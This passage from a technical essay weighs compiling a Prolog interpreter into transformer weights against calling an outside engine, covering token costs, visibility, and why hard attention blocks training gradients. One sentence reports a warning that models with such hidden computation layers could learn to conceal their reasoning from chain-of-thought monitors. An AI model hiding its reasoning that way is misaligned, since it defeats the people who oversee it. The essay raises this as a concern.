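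A Prolog engine run this way would need many tokens. If the engine used 200 WebAssembly instructions for each Prolog inference, and each instruction took five tokens, a query with three inferences would need 3,000 tokens, or a tenth of a second at Percepta's speed. The tabled Fibonacci program in the SWI-Prolog manual, with 52,991 inferences, would need 53 million tokens and about half an hour. If the software kept every key and value as a 32-bit number, that trace would fill about 107 gigabytes. In Percepta's format, an engine of 20,000 instructions would also take up 100,000 tokens before the query began. The compiler could avoid this by writing the engine itself into the weights, which Tzamos proposes for programs in general.

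Chawla and Dhiman's result suggests a better design, in which a compiler builds Prolog's basic operations directly into the layers, without a general-purpose processor in between. Many Prolog systems already translate programs into instructions for the Warren Abstract Machine, such as "unify this argument with that constant". An interpreter for these instructions would need far fewer tokens per inference, although unifying two large terms would still take many steps.

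In return for this cost, a user would gain less than one might expect over a tool call:

- **Accuracy.** An outside Prolog engine is just as exact. The language model would still have to write the program and the query, so translation errors would remain.
- **Independence from other software.** The engine would travel with the model in a single file. But Qwenputer still needs its driver, and Percepta's speed depends on special search software.
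- **Visibility.** Tzamos calls tool use opaque because the model receives only a result, whereas a trace shows every step. However, an ordinary Prolog engine can also print its steps, and in a far more readable form than WebAssembly bytes. In Qwenputer, the working data are in hidden tables. Agrawal warns in a follow-up that models with such layers could learn to hide their reasoning there from people who monitor the chain of thought.
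- **Use of intermediate results.** A language model could in principle notice that a search was going badly and change the program halfway through. None of these systems does this, and Qwenputer deliberately hides the running calculation from the language layers.

### Whether a gradient can pass through

Another claimed advantage of an interpreter made of network layers is that it would be trainable. According to the austegard.com post, the whole system can learn end to end, and compiled weights are the only way to backpropagate through a computation. Both DeepProbLog and the differentiable computer of Saldyt and Kambhampati are counterexamples to the second claim. Whether the first holds depends on what training is supposed to change.

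A developer can train the interpreter's compiled weights on recorded traces with the usual loss, but even small changes to those weights could make the arithmetic inexact. Keeping the weights fixed avoids this. The gradient would then have to pass back through the interpreter to the language model so that the model learns to write better programs.

Hard attention blocks that gradient. In the lookup for address 3, a small change in the query leaves address 3 with the highest score, so the head returns the same value. The derivative with respect to the address is zero, as it was for the choice between `bob` and `rob`. A gradient can still reach the value that the head fetched, but it carries no information about whether another address would have been better. Choosing a definite token at every step of the trace also blocks the gradient.

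Normal attention would give a gradient, but it mixes the values. With scores of 5, 8, 9 and 8, the right value gets only 57 per cent of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises this to 99.991 per cent, but the gradient almost disappears because the neighbouring addresses now have hardly any influence. If the remaining error built up over 10,000 lookups, the correct value would keep only about 40 per cent of the weight.

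Threshold units can remove small errors by rounding each value back to an exact 0 or 1. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs transformers that simulate Turing machines with softmax attention, so exact computation does not require hard attention. But a unit that removes small errors gives the same output for slightly different inputs, so its derivative there is zero. Any machine that corrects small errors at every step therefore also blocks the gradients used for training.

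A developer could train with a differentiable approximation of the interpreter and use the exact version afterwards. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest this for their computer, but their system already had trouble learning to sort when the program took a few hundred steps. A Prolog engine running on WebAssembly would need more steps than that for a single inference, if the estimate of 200 instructions is about right. Training with rewards would also work with compiled weights, but it uses only the engine's result, so an ordinary Prolog engine outside the model would provide the same training signal with much less computation.
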